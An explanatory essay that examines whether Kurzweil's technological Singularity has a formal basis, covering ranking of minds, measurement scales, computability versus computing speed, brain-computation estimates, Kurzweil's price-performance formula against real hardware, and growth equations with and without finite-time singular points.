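# Does Kurzweil's Singularity have a formal basis in levels of intelligence and computing power?

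## What did Kurzweil mean by the Singularity, and what would a formal basis be?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future event in which machines surpass human intelligence and technological change then moves beyond human understanding or control. Several writers discussed it during the twentieth century. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) popularised the idea in *The Singularity Is Near* and gave the capitalised word his own definition, a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". He expects people to merge with their machines during that period, and the machine part of their minds to outgrow the biological part.

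Kurzweil defines the Singularity only by the pace of change. But in his account of how this change happens, machines reach human intelligence, surpass it, and keep getting more intelligent as computers grow more powerful. That account makes sense only if minds can be put in some kind of order, with humans at a definite place in it.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The use of "singularity" for a turning point in history goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. In 1958 his colleague Stanisław Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. The remark contains no ranking of minds and no mention of intelligent machines. Kurzweil interprets it as a claim that progress is exponential, meaning that it multiplies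 by a constant factor in each period. But the remark describes only acceleration, and many curves accelerate without being exponential.

Intelligent machines entered the discussion in 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design more intelligent machines, which do the same in turn. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, combined Good's idea with von Neumann's word "singularity". He wrote about a technological singularity in the magazine *Omni* in 1983, in a 1986 novel, and in a 1993 paper for a NASA symposium. Vinge held that the arrival of beings with greater than human intelligence would start the runaway process, and wrote that he would be surprised if they arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

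Kurzweil adopted the word but explains it differently, by analogy with mathematics, where 1/x grows past every limit as x shrinks towards zero, and with the physics of black holes. He writes that growth rates will stay finite and will only look vertical to a person without enhancements. He uses a black hole's event horizon, the boundary past which an outside observer cannot see, as an image of how little people can now grasp of life after the Singularity. He applies the image loosely, since he also thinks that human powers of abstraction are good enough to say meaningful things about what lies beyond. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected in 2007 that the various senses of the word do not fit together. Kurzweil extends present trends smoothly past the arrival of superhuman machines, which is in tension with Good's sudden upswing and with Vinge's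 claim that nobody can predict what follows.

Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, was more conciliatory. He found acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence (intelligence far above the human level) in every careful account. But he also thought that writers confuse two scenarios, one in which artificial minds overtake people and one in which people amplify their own intelligence. He placed Kurzweil in the second. In that scenario the human level itself rises, so ranking an intelligence "above" it means little without a fixed reference point. Kurzweil could use the unaided biological brain, whose intelligence he describes as effectively fixed in capacity.

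### 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil makes two forecasts that his readers often treat as one. He expects a machine to match a human being by 2029, as judged by the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A machine passes the Turing test if people who converse with it by text cannot tell it from a person. Kurzweil first gave the 2029 date in 1999, and in 2005 he again predicted that a machine would pass by the end of the 2020s. He expects the Singularity later, around 2045, based on long-term trends, chiefly in computing power.

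In his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil keeps both dates. He expects that in the 2030s people will connect the upper layers of the brain's cortex to computers in the cloud, and that the nonbiological part of a mind will soon have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part. He expects that multiple to reach many millions by 2045.

He has since repeated the earlier date. The Korean journalist 이 (2026), in *2032년 이후 노화로 죽지 않는 시대 온다…AI로 수명 되돌려*, reports a talk at the HumanX conference in San Francisco on 7 April 2026. Kurzweil said there that artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across the board, will certainly exist by 2029 at the latest, even if its definition may be vague. The report also dates the merging of brains with AI to the 2030s and the end of death from ageing to after 2032, but it does not mention 2045. Kurzweil's deadline is firm,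 but a formal treatment would also need a precise definition of artificial general intelligence.

Many other authors, including the computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann in 2012, use the word for the point at which non-biological intelligence reaches and passes the human level. Kurzweil expects that, or something close to it, in 2029. The choice of definition also affects what counts as evidence. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declared that "we are now in the singularity". That was nineteen years before Kurzweil's predicted date for the Singularity, but in Wiedermann's sense the remark would be a claim about how present machines compare with people.

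Kurzweil is partly to blame for the confusion. He divides the history of the universe into six epochs, the fifth of which is the merger of human intelligence with technology. In 2005 he wrote that the Singularity begins with the fifth epoch, and in 2024 that humanity will enter that epoch when a machine passes the Turing test, which he expects in about 2029. Together, these statements imply that the Singularity begins in about 2029. His date of 2045 must then mark when the transformation becomes profound, but he gives no sharp threshold for that.

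### Four requirements

Wiedermann took from Kurzweil the idea of ordered "intelligence levels", including a human level and others above it, and asked what theory was behind it. He observed that the AI literature had paid little explicit attention to studying the power of intelligent systems formally, or to whether that power has limits. He made one exception for the recurring idea, best known from the physicist Roger Penrose, that the human mind can do things no ordinary computer can.

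Wiedermann's complaint goes too far as a statement about measures of intelligence in general. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had published a formal score for the intelligence of any agent, whether human, animal or machine. Eden discusses the score at some length, but he found that it had not clarified in practical terms what artificial intelligence means, and in 2016 he still listed a metric for the progress of AI among the open questions. Wiedermann's complaint holds up better against writers on the Singularity. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller, 2020) made a similar complaint eight years after Wiedermann, saying that Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom seem to assume that intelligence has a single dimension, and that neither discusses intelligence at any length.

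A formal basis for Kurzweil's Singularity in levels of intelligence and computing power would need a defined ranking of minds, a place for human intelligence in that ranking, room for minds above the human level, and a rule that connects computing power with a mind's position in the ranking.

A defined ranking is a procedure that takes any two minds and determines which ranks higher, or that the two can't be compared. A description of intelligence doesn't by itself provide such a ranking. TechRadar's *Ray Kurzweil’s 1991 AI predictions feel strikingly familiar today* reprints a definition Kurzweil gave in a 1991 interview, which describes intelligence as the ability to use limited resources effectively, through abstract reasoning, recognising patterns and solving problems in a limited time. The definition is sensible, but it gives no way to rank a system that recognises patterns superbly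 and reasons badly against one that does the reverse.

The human level of intelligence is hard to locate. People differ from one another, and the same person can do more with a pencil, a library or a laptop than without, so the ranking has to specify whose intelligence it places and with what tools. Kurzweil uses the Turing test to set the level. He concedes that Turing never specified how to run it, and he has a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor under rules he considers much harder than other versions. He also points out that a program that solved any mathematical problem instantly would give itself away, so a machine that passes will have to hide some of its abilities, and by then it will be far beyond the best humans in most fields. If he is right, no machine will ever exactly match a person's abilities, because machines will already be ahead in many respects when they catch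 up in the last few, in 2029.

Whether anything can rank above the human level also depends on the ranking. A child can learn never to lose at noughts and crosses, and no computer can improve on that. In chess there was room above the best human player, Garry Kasparov, whom a machine beat in 1997. Whether there is such room in thinking in general has to be established for each proposed ranking, and faster computers alone do not settle it.

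The remaining requirement is a rule connecting computing power with position. At a minimum, it should guarantee that more computing power never moves a machine down and eventually moves it up. To support a date, the rule would also have to be quantitative. Kurzweil writes that brain size and computer capacity are "enabling factors" for intelligence, but that neither is its sole determinant. In his 2005 timetable, supercomputers would have the hardware to emulate human intelligence by about 2010, but effective software models of it would follow only in the mid-2020s. Machines would therefore have the computing power of a human brain for about fifteen years before they had its intelligence.

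### Orders and scales

In mathematics, a total order is a ranking in which any two items can be compared. The finishing times in a race form a total order, because for any two runners, either one was faster or they tied. In a partial order, some pairs may not be comparable. Suppose we rank one person above another only if she speaks every language the other speaks and at least one more. Someone who speaks English, French and Chinese then ranks above someone who speaks only English and French. But someone who speaks only English and French does not rank above, below or equal to someone who speaks only English and Chinese.

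Let a ≤ b mean that a ranks below b or equal to it. Partial and total orders both require that a ≤ a, that a ≤ b and b ≤ c together imply a ≤ c, and that a ≤ b and b ≤ a both hold only when a and b occupy the same position. A total order also requires that any two positions be comparable, so that either a ≤ b or b ≤ a. Müller attributes to Kurzweil and Bostrom the still stronger assumption that intelligent agents are well-ordered, which means that they are totally ordered and every non-empty collection of them has a lowest member. Comparability is the property that matters most for claims about machines surpassing people. In a partial order, a machine could improve forever without rising above the human position, just as someone who learned a hundred languages but not French would still not outrank someone who speaks English and French.

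Weighting the parts of a partial order can always turn it into a total one. In the decathlon, for example, one athlete jumps further and another runs faster, and a points table turns ten results into a single sum. The winner depends on the table as well as the athletes, since a different table might produce a different winner. Any single score for intelligence also depends on its weights, so it needs an explanation of where they come from.

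If a total order exists, how much its numbers mean depends on what measurement theory calls the type of scale. Finishing places in a race form an ordinal scale. Second place comes before third, but the gap between them could be a second or a minute, and any other increasing numbers would work just as well as labels. Temperature in degrees Celsius is an interval scale, on which differences are meaningful but ratios are not. A day at 20 °C is not twice as hot as a day at 10 °C, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50 degrees. An interval scale can be relabelled only by a function of the form *ax* + *b*, with *a* positive. Length is a ratio scale. It has a true zero and permits only a change of unit (*ax*), so a plank of four metres is twice as long as one of two metres in any unit.

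Different claims about the Singularity require different scales. The claim that a machine is more intelligent than any person requires only an ordinal scale. Saying that intelligence rises by larger and larger steps requires an interval scale, because it involves comparing differences. Saying that it grows exponentially requires a ratio scale. With only an ordinal scale, an analyst could label the same succession of machines 1, 2, 3, 4 or 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000, so the shape of the curve would depend on the choice of labels.

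Kurzweil regularly writes as if intelligence could be measured on a ratio scale. He imagines 1,000 scientists, each 1,000 times more intelligent than today's and working 1,000 times faster, and concludes that a year would be like a millennium to them. When they become a million times more intelligent and a million times faster, he says, an hour yields a century of progress. Speed alone accounts for both results, since a thousandfold speed-up turns one year into a thousand, and a million hours is about 114 years. The multiples of intelligence play no part in either calculation, perhaps because speed has a ratio scale and "times more intelligent" has none until someone defines it.

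### Two meanings of computational power

The phrase "computational power" is similarly misleading, and explaining why takes some theory. In 1936 Turing described an imaginary machine that is now the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has an unlimited tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. Each rule applies to one combination of the machine's internal state and the symbol under the head, and specifies which symbol to write, which direction to move and which state to enter next. The machine follows these rules step by step and stops if it reaches a halting state. This simple machine can run any program that an ordinary computer can, given enough time.

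There are nevertheless well-defined problems that no Turing machine can solve. The best known is the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and every input, whether the program ever stops. Running the program gives an answer only if it stops, since a program that is still running after a thousand years might stop the next day. For example, a program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Nobody knows whether it would stop, because nobody has proved or disproved Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that no such number exists.

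Turing proved that no single program can answer all such questions. Suppose a program H could. A programmer could then write another program, D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. D then does the opposite, looping for ever if H's output is "stops" and stopping if H's output is "runs for ever". When D is given its own text, it stops only if H's output was "runs for ever", and it runs for ever only if H's output was "stops". H is wrong in either case, so H cannot exist.

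Computational power can therefore mean either computing rate or computability class. The computing rate is the number of operations a machine performs per second, which Kurzweil gives in calculations per second (cps). The computability class is the set of problems that a type of machine can solve given unlimited time and memory. Kurzweil recalls working in 1968 on what was then the most powerful computer in New England, an IBM 360 Model 91 that executed a million instructions per second. A present-day phone is thousands of times faster, but with unlimited time and memory the two machines could solve exactly the same problems, so they belong to the same computability class.

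Kurzweil's case for the Singularity rests on growth in computing rate. The levels that Wiedermann later defined are computability classes, and speeding up a machine does not move it to a higher class. A machine a trillion times faster does in about half a minute what previously took a million years, but it still cannot solve the halting problem. There could therefore be endlessly many levels above the human one, and Kurzweil's growing computing rate would still give machines no way to reach them. If machines are ranked by computing rate instead, more computing power means a higher level by definition, but only because the ranking equates intelligence with processing power, an identification in which Müller sees "obvious weaknesses".

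## How does Kurzweil turn computing power into a date?

Kurzweil estimates how many calculations per second a human brain performs and how many a fixed sum of money will buy in each future year. Dividing the second number by the first gives how many brains' worth of computing the money buys. His hardware dates are the years in which that result passes some milestone, such as one brain or all human brains together.

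### How many calculations a brain performs

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil puts the capacity of the brain at about 10¹⁶ calculations per second (cps). This figure is for a functional simulation, which reproduces what each region of the brain does without copying its individual cells. He estimates that simulating every neuron and connection in detail would take 10¹⁹ cps. He gets this by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 10³ connections per neuron, 10² transactions per second at each connection and 10³ calculations per transaction.

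Four years earlier, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) had reached nearly the lower figure by almost the same multiplication. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 10³ connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. The gap between his low and high estimates therefore comes almost entirely from whether one event at a connection counts as one calculation or a thousand. That depends on how much of a neuron's chemistry matters for thinking, so a more accurate count of neurons would not settle it.

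In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing power from that of the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs do a job similar to the retina's. The retina seems to process about ten images a second, each with a million points, and a program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point. A program would therefore need about 10⁹ instructions per second to match the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives an estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

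Moravec's estimate depends heavily on his choice to scale by volume. His figures give the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000, so scaling by neurons would have given 10¹² instructions per second. Ralph Merkle did scale by neurons in *Brain limits*, and got a range of 10¹² to 10¹⁴ operations per second because he was unsure how many neurons a brain has. Moravec also noted that his total allows each neuron about 1,000 instructions per second, which is probably too few to simulate a real one. He was assuming efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

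According to the Foresight Institute, a technology think tank, Kurzweil and Moravec differ because Kurzweil assumes that engineers will have to copy the brain's circuits at a fairly low level, while Moravec assumes that they can find shortcuts for much of what the brain does inefficiently. This explanation fits Kurzweil's 2001 calculation better than his 2005 account, in which he used the higher figure of 10¹⁹ only for a detailed copy.

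Later estimates still differ widely. In their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that simulating the brain as a network of spiking neurons would take about 10¹⁸ operations per second, and that modelling the electrical activity within each cell would take about 10²². In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated how much computing power a program would need to match the brain at its tasks, by whatever method. He thought 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough, and that more than 10²¹ was unlikely to be needed. By 2024, Kurzweil had lowered his own estimate to 10¹⁴, a hundredth of his 2005 figure.

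### What a thousand dollars buys

In 1998 the most powerful experimental supercomputers were within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's estimate, but they cost tens of millions of dollars. He saw no reason to use one to create a single artificial human when there were already millions of real people, and concluded that AI research would have to wait until that much computing power became affordable. Kurzweil also takes price into account, usually by tracking how much computing power $1,000 buys.

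In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000, in constant dollars, of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers on a logarithmic graph. Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line on such a graph, but his line curved upwards. By his account, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He calls this double exponential growth, because the rate of exponential growth is itself growing exponentially. He expected it to outlast Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, which he thought would end by 2019. Four earlier technologies had each given way to a faster one, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to come next.

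The appendix also tries to derive double exponential growth from differential equations, but the dates come from a curve fitted to the data. With S for calculations per second per $1,000, and ^ for "to the power of", the curve is

S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

The constants 6.00 and 20.40 set the curve's values in 1900 and 2000. In 1900 the inner power equals 1, so the exponent is 6.00 − 11.00 = −5, and $1,000 buys about one calculation every 28 hours. In 2000 the exponent is 20.40 − 11.00 = 9.40, which gives about 2.5 billion calculations per second (cps). For 2023, (20.40/6.00)^1.23 is about 4.505, so the exponent is 6.00 × 4.505 − 11.00 = 16.03, and $1,000 buys slightly more than 10¹⁶ cps, the equivalent of one human brain.

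*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* gives two further dates. Kurzweil expects a brain's worth of computing to cost one cent in about 2037, when $1,000 buys 10²¹ cps. He rounds the human race to ten billion brains, which together perform 10²⁶ cps, and expects that much computing to cost $1,000 in about 2049. The formula reproduces both dates with a doubling time that keeps shortening, from about 14 months in 2000 to 11 months in 2023 and 8 months in 2049.

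### The formula against real hardware

For 2026 the formula gives about 1.1 × 10¹⁷ cps per $1,000, equivalent to eleven human brains at Kurzweil's 2005 estimate. Real computers provide much less computing power per dollar. On the radio programme Science Friday, Kurzweil said the latest point on his graph was 135 billion calculations per second per constant dollar, or 1.35 × 10¹⁴ per $1,000. The graph in his 2024 book ends in 2023, and the formula gives about 80 times as much for that year.

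The figure of 135 billion matches the book, where Kurzweil writes that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005. In a review for *The Spectator*, David Honigmann gives the 2005 level as about 12 million computations per second per dollar, and 11,200 times that is about 134 billion. Honigmann's figure for the present is only 48 billion, which would make the shortfall larger. Under the formula, computing per dollar grows about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023, roughly twenty times the growth Kurzweil reports.

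A chip can do more operations per second on short, imprecise numbers than on long ones, so a comparison between the formula and a real product has to specify the number format. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card went on sale in October 2022 at a list price of $1,599. Its advertised peak is about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, counting a shortcut that skips some multiplications by zero. That is about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per $1,000, a twelfth of what the formula gives for the end of 2022, and the price doesn't include the rest of the computer. The card's peak on 32-bit numbers is about a sixteenth of its 8-bit peak.

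Kurzweil's "calculation" has no fixed format, which gives him some room for defence. In the 2001 essay, he says that his figures from 2000 onwards assume the simple calculations of a neural network, which he thought at least 100 times cheaper than those of an ordinary processor. If his 135 billion counted conventional operations, that factor of 100 would more than cover the shortfall. But the low-precision arithmetic of AI chips is already the cheaper kind of calculation he had in mind, and the RTX 4090 still falls well short when using it.

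The growth rate is a bigger problem for the formula than the shortfall in any one year. In 2024 Kurzweil gave a doubling time of about sixteen months, which matches an 11,200-fold increase over eighteen years. The formula's growth rate reached that pace in about 1992 and has kept rising since. He now describes his graph as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, whereas in 2001 his main finding was that the line was not straight. The new graph starts in 1939, which leaves out some of the slow early decades, but the figures since 2005 show ordinary exponential growth at a slower pace than the formula requires. If the sixteen-month doubling has continued since 2023, $1,000 buys about 6 × 10¹⁴ cps in 2026, and the formula's figure is too high by a factor of about 170.

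Even so, Kurzweil can say that $1,000 bought one human brain's worth of computing in 2023, as he predicted. Hardware fell short of the formula by a factor of 80, but he had since lowered his estimate of the brain's computing power by a factor of 100.

### How much the brain estimate matters

Kurzweil argued in 2001 that raising or lowering estimates of the brain's computing capacity by orders of magnitude would shift his dates by relatively few years, which is true under his formula. The table gives the year in which $1,000 buys each capacity, first by the formula and then by a steady doubling every sixteen months from 1.35 × 10¹⁴ cps in 2023.

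| Capacity (cps) | Whose estimate | Kurzweil's formula | Sixteen-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | Merkle, low end | 2010 | 2014 |
| 10¹⁴ | Moravec; Kurzweil in 2024 | 2017 | 2022 |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith, probably enough | 2020 | 2027 |
| 10¹⁶ | Kurzweil in 2005, functional simulation | 2023 | 2031 |
| 10¹⁸ | Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking neurons | 2029 | 2040 |
| 10¹⁹ | Kurzweil in 2005, detailed simulation | 2031 | 2045 |
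| 10²⁶ | Kurzweil in 2005, ten billion brains | 2049 | 2076 |

Simulating the brain in detail rather than functionally requires 1,000 times as much computing power. By the formula, this delays the date by about eight years. The delay would be about thirteen years if computing per dollar doubled every sixteen months, and twenty if it doubled only every two years, a common version of Moore's law, since a factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings. Kurzweil's dates are insensitive to the brain estimate only because his curve gets steeper. Without that acceleration, the disagreements among serious estimates of the brain would shift the dates by decades.

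### From one brain to 2045

The 2045 date comes from an argument in the body of the book, separate from the appendix, where no milestone falls in that year. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, reconstructs the argument in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. According to this reconstruction, Kurzweil expects the world's annual spending on computation to rise from more than $10¹¹ in 2005 to $10¹² by 2030, which is a billion purchases of $1,000 each. He expects $1,000 to buy about 10¹⁷ cps in the early 2030s, so one year's new hardware would supply at least 10²⁶ cps, as much as all living human brains. By the mid-2040s, he expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ cps and one year's new hardware to supply 10³⁵ cps.

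In *A singularity q + a*, Kurzweil (2005) sets the Singularity in 2045 because, he says, the nonbiological intelligence created that year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. He thinks the early 2030s are too early because the expansion of intelligence will not yet be profound enough.

AI Impacts objects that nothing singles out this multiple. If the Singularity is a particular event, it is unclear why it should happen when a year's hardware has a billion times humanity's capacity, or why matching humanity in the early 2030s would not already be disruptive. The arithmetic supports the objection. The billion is an annual budget of a trillion dollars divided by $1,000, because Kurzweil chose the moment when $1,000 buys one human race's worth of computing. If he had chosen $100, the multiple would have been ten billion.

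The choice of multiple greatly affects the date. With a trillion dollars a year and Kurzweil's formula, new hardware matches humanity in 2026 and reaches a thousand times humanity in 2034, a million times in 2042 and a billion times in 2049. In 2045 it is only about 24 million times humanity. The body of the book and its appendix therefore differ by about four years, which is small compared with the 23 years between the lowest and highest of these multiples.

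AI Impacts concedes that the billionfold multiple might make some sense as an upper bound, a point by which something disruptive should have happened. This is a reasonable defense of the argument, but it turns a forecast for 2045 into a claim about the latest plausible date, and that claim still depends on software that can use the hardware.

AI Impacts also found that Kurzweil compares the brains alive at one time with the hardware produced in one year, when he should use all the hardware in operation. If production doubles every year, all the hardware ever made amounts to only twice the latest year's output, so the correction moves the date by about a year at most. A more serious gap is in his argument that a machine at the human level will "necessarily soar past it" because computers are fast, remember accurately and can copy what they learn. His example is speech recognition software,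 which his company spent years training and a customer could then download in seconds. AI Impacts points out that having some advantages over people does not give a machine an advantage overall.

In his 2024 book, Kurzweil ties 2045 to a different multiple, with people's own minds extended many millions of times. If the computing power that $1,000 buys doubles every sixteen months, it would reach about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ cps in 2045. That equals some 125,000 brains at his new estimate of 10¹⁴ cps per brain, so a ten-million-fold extension would cost about $80,000 per person, which is plausible. His 2005 criterion was that a year's new hardware would have a billion times humanity's capacity. By that criterion, the Singularity would slip to about 2067, even with the lower brain estimate and a trillion dollars a year spent on hardware. Kurzweil could keep the 2045 date because he had never defined the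 Singularity by a particular multiple.

### Whether software keeps pace

All these dates are for hardware. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that enough hardware is "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human levels of ability, and he repeated the point in 2005. His hardware forecast was about right. He predicted 10¹⁶ cps for about 2010, and Japan's K computer passed that mark in November 2011 on the standard benchmark, which uses 64-bit numbers. By November 2024 the American machine El Capitan was running at about 1.7 × 10¹⁸, or 170 times his 2005 estimate for one brain. Neither machine showed anything like human intelligence, which supports his point that hardware is not sufficient. It is also consistent with his timetable, which put the software in the mid-2020s.

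His case for that timing relied on brain research. According to AI Impacts, he argued that the resolution of brain scanning and the size of brain databases were each doubling about once a year, and that researchers quickly turned such data into working models. In the question-and-answer essay, Kurzweil said that researchers had mathematical models of a couple of dozen brain regions, including the cerebellum, which contains more than half of the brain's neurons. He expected models of the whole brain to follow. These would give engineers more techniques for building AI, so they would not need to copy any particular person's brain.

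A growth rate gives a date only when combined with a starting point and a target. Kurzweil has both for hardware, though the target of 10¹⁶ may be uncertain. For software, he has the growth rate of scanning data but no measure of how much understanding an intelligent program requires or how much researchers already had. AI Impacts similarly objects that he shows software developing fast in some sense but never measures its progress in years or compares it with that of hardware. The neuroscientist David Linden challenged the growth rate itself, arguing that Kurzweil had confused collecting data with gaining insight, and that insight into the brain was growing only linearly while the data grew exponentially.

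The mid-2020s passed without a working model of the whole human brain. AI advanced quickly anyway, mostly through neural networks that learn from large collections of text and images. In 2024 Kurzweil gave a different account of how hardware and software are connected. He recalls that in 1964 Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early neural network called the Perceptron, told him that adding layers would overcome its limitations. Rosenblatt never got to test this, and for decades networks with many layers needed more computing power and training data than anyone could practically supply. Kurzweil calculates that computing per dollar grew about 2.8 billion-fold between 1969 and 2016, and says that this growth finally made the method work.

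This is a better argument than the one from brain scanning, because it explains why software might improve when hardware does, even if nobody understands the brain. But it explains, after the fact, the success of one existing method that needed cheaper computers. It would support a date only if we knew how much intelligence each further increase in computing power adds, and Kurzweil's formula has no term for intelligence.

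## Do the growth equations contain a singular point?

A growth equation has a singular point, in the mathematical sense from which Kurzweil drew his analogy, if the growing quantity passes every finite value before some fixed date. The appendix with Kurzweil's price-performance formula also contains differential equations, which relate how fast a quantity grows to how large it already is. None of the equations he adopts has a singular point. He shows that similar equations do, and explains why he rejects them.

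### Infinity at a finite date

The simple equation dW/dt = W² has a singular point. Here dW/dt is the rate at which a quantity W grows. Suppose W is 1 at time 0. Dividing both sides by W² and integrating gives −1/W = t + c, where c is a constant. Setting t = 0 and W = 1 gives c = −1, so W = 1/(1 − t). W reaches 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9 and 1,000 at t = 0.999, and at t = 1 it is infinite. The first doubling takes half a unit of time, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on. These times add up to 1, so infinitely many doublings fit into one unit of time.

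In exponential growth, where dW/dt = W, every doubling takes the same amount of time. In double exponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the last, but the times shrink only about as fast as the fractions 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. The sum of these fractions grows without limit, so W cannot double infinitely many times by a fixed date. The table compares the three kinds of growth, starting from W = 1. The middle column uses one of Kurzweil's equations, in which ln is the natural logarithm.

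| Time | dW/dt = W (exponential) | dW/dt = W + W ln W (double exponential) | dW/dt = W² (singular) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.7 | 5.4 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 5.6 | infinite |
| 2 | 7.4 | 595 | no value |
| 3 | 20 | about 190 million | no value |

### Kurzweil's equations

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil writes V for the "velocity" of computation, in calculations per second per unit cost, and W for the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. He assumes that velocity is proportional to knowledge, V = c₁W, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to velocity, dW/dt = c₂V. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, and the solution, W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), is ordinary exponential growth.

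Kurzweil's data seemed to show the growth rate itself rising, so he adds the resources that people spend on computing, N, and assumes that they grow exponentially too, N = c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge now grows at the rate dW/dt = c₂NV, which equals c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W. Because the factor multiplying W grows exponentially, W grows double exponentially, but it remains finite at every date.

This result depends on N growing on a fixed schedule, regardless of W. But Kurzweil writes in the appendix that the growing power of technology makes the economy grow, which suggests that N should depend on W. If N were proportional to W, the equation would become dW/dt = kW², where k is a constant, and would have a singular point. The same would happen if N were proportional to any positive power of W, however small.

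Kurzweil notes that dW/dt = W^a has a singular point whenever a is greater than 1. He prefers the double exponential because it matches the trends he has plotted, and because he finds it hard to imagine infinite knowledge when matter and energy are apparently finite. He also derives the double exponential from dW/dt = W + W ln W, where the W ln W term represents a network effect. He argues that each of the n users of a network such as the internet gets a benefit proportional to log n, so the whole network is worth n log n. He thinks Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, overstated the value as n². With Metcalfe's estimate, the network term would be W², and the equation would have a singular point at about t = 0.69 if W started at 1.

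Neither of Kurzweil's reasons settles the question. Finite resources also rule out endless double exponential growth, which eventually exceeds any limit. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that an equation with a singular point can describe a process well until the process nears some ceiling, just as an exponential describes a population until overcrowding sets in. Finite resources show that all these equations must eventually fail, but not which of them is right until then. As for the trends, Kurzweil's own figures since 2005 show ordinary exponential growth.

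### Moravec and Solomonoff

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), Moravec used the same letters for almost the same quantities but got a singular point. He assumed that equal additions to knowledge (W) multiply computer speed (V) by the same factor, so V = e^W. If a constant number of people do all the research, knowledge grows steadily (dW/dt = 1) and speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do all the research, dW/dt = V, so dV/dt = V², the worked example above with a different letter.

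The version Moravec considered most realistic adds the two contributions, dW/dt = 1 + V. Its solution is V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1), with the singular point at t = 0. The approach to this point would be hard to notice. If human research alone doubles speed every eighteen months, V is only about 1% above the old trend ten years before the singular point and twice the trend eighteen months before it.

Moravec then called the assumption V = e^W "surely too optimistic". New knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect, and searching a growing store of knowledge may take more computing. He tried weaker assumptions and found the singular point surprisingly hard to remove. It remained when he replaced W in the exponent with its square root or fourth root. With V = W, growth was only exponential. With V = W², which would follow if the power of each computer and the number of computers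 both grew in proportion to knowledge, the solution is W = tan(t), which becomes infinite at t = π/2.

Kurzweil also observes that innovations multiply one another's effects. He calls his choice to make V only proportional to W "actually a conservative assumption". Moravec's results show that this assumption slows the growth and also removes the singular point.

Moravec could not find the exact boundary between V = W and V = W². Ord gives a general test for any equation dA/dt = f(A). A small increase in A takes a time proportional to 1/f(A), so the time to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting value upwards. If that integral is finite, the equation has a singular point. The integral is finite for A² and A^1.001, but infinite for A log A, which gives a double exponential. Growth can therefore keep accelerating for ever without a singular point, though only for a narrow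 range of equations.

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff proposed a model with a singular point in 1985. In Ord's account, AI systems take over the work of improving computers, and each doubling of computer speed doubles the speed at which they work. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) instead describes Solomonoff's model as one of a research community of people and machines that grows with spending on AI and with computing power per dollar, but it also classes the model as having a singular point.

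In Ord's version, the twenty-first doubling would take about a minute, including the time to design and make the new hardware. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that this "generation time", the time for one round of improvement, can shrink towards zero. If it cannot, there is no singular point, however large the improvements are. Suppose A grows by A² in each round and each round takes a year. Starting from 1, A becomes 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million in the fifth year, but it is always finite. If the rounds instead shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time, A becomes infinite even if each round adds only 1.

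### Weak and strong singularities

Kendiukhov distinguishes a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong singularity, in which machine intelligence approaches infinity in a finite time. He prefers the strong definition because nobody agrees on how to measure intelligence or where the human level lies. Machine intelligence that grows towards infinity must pass the human level, wherever that is.

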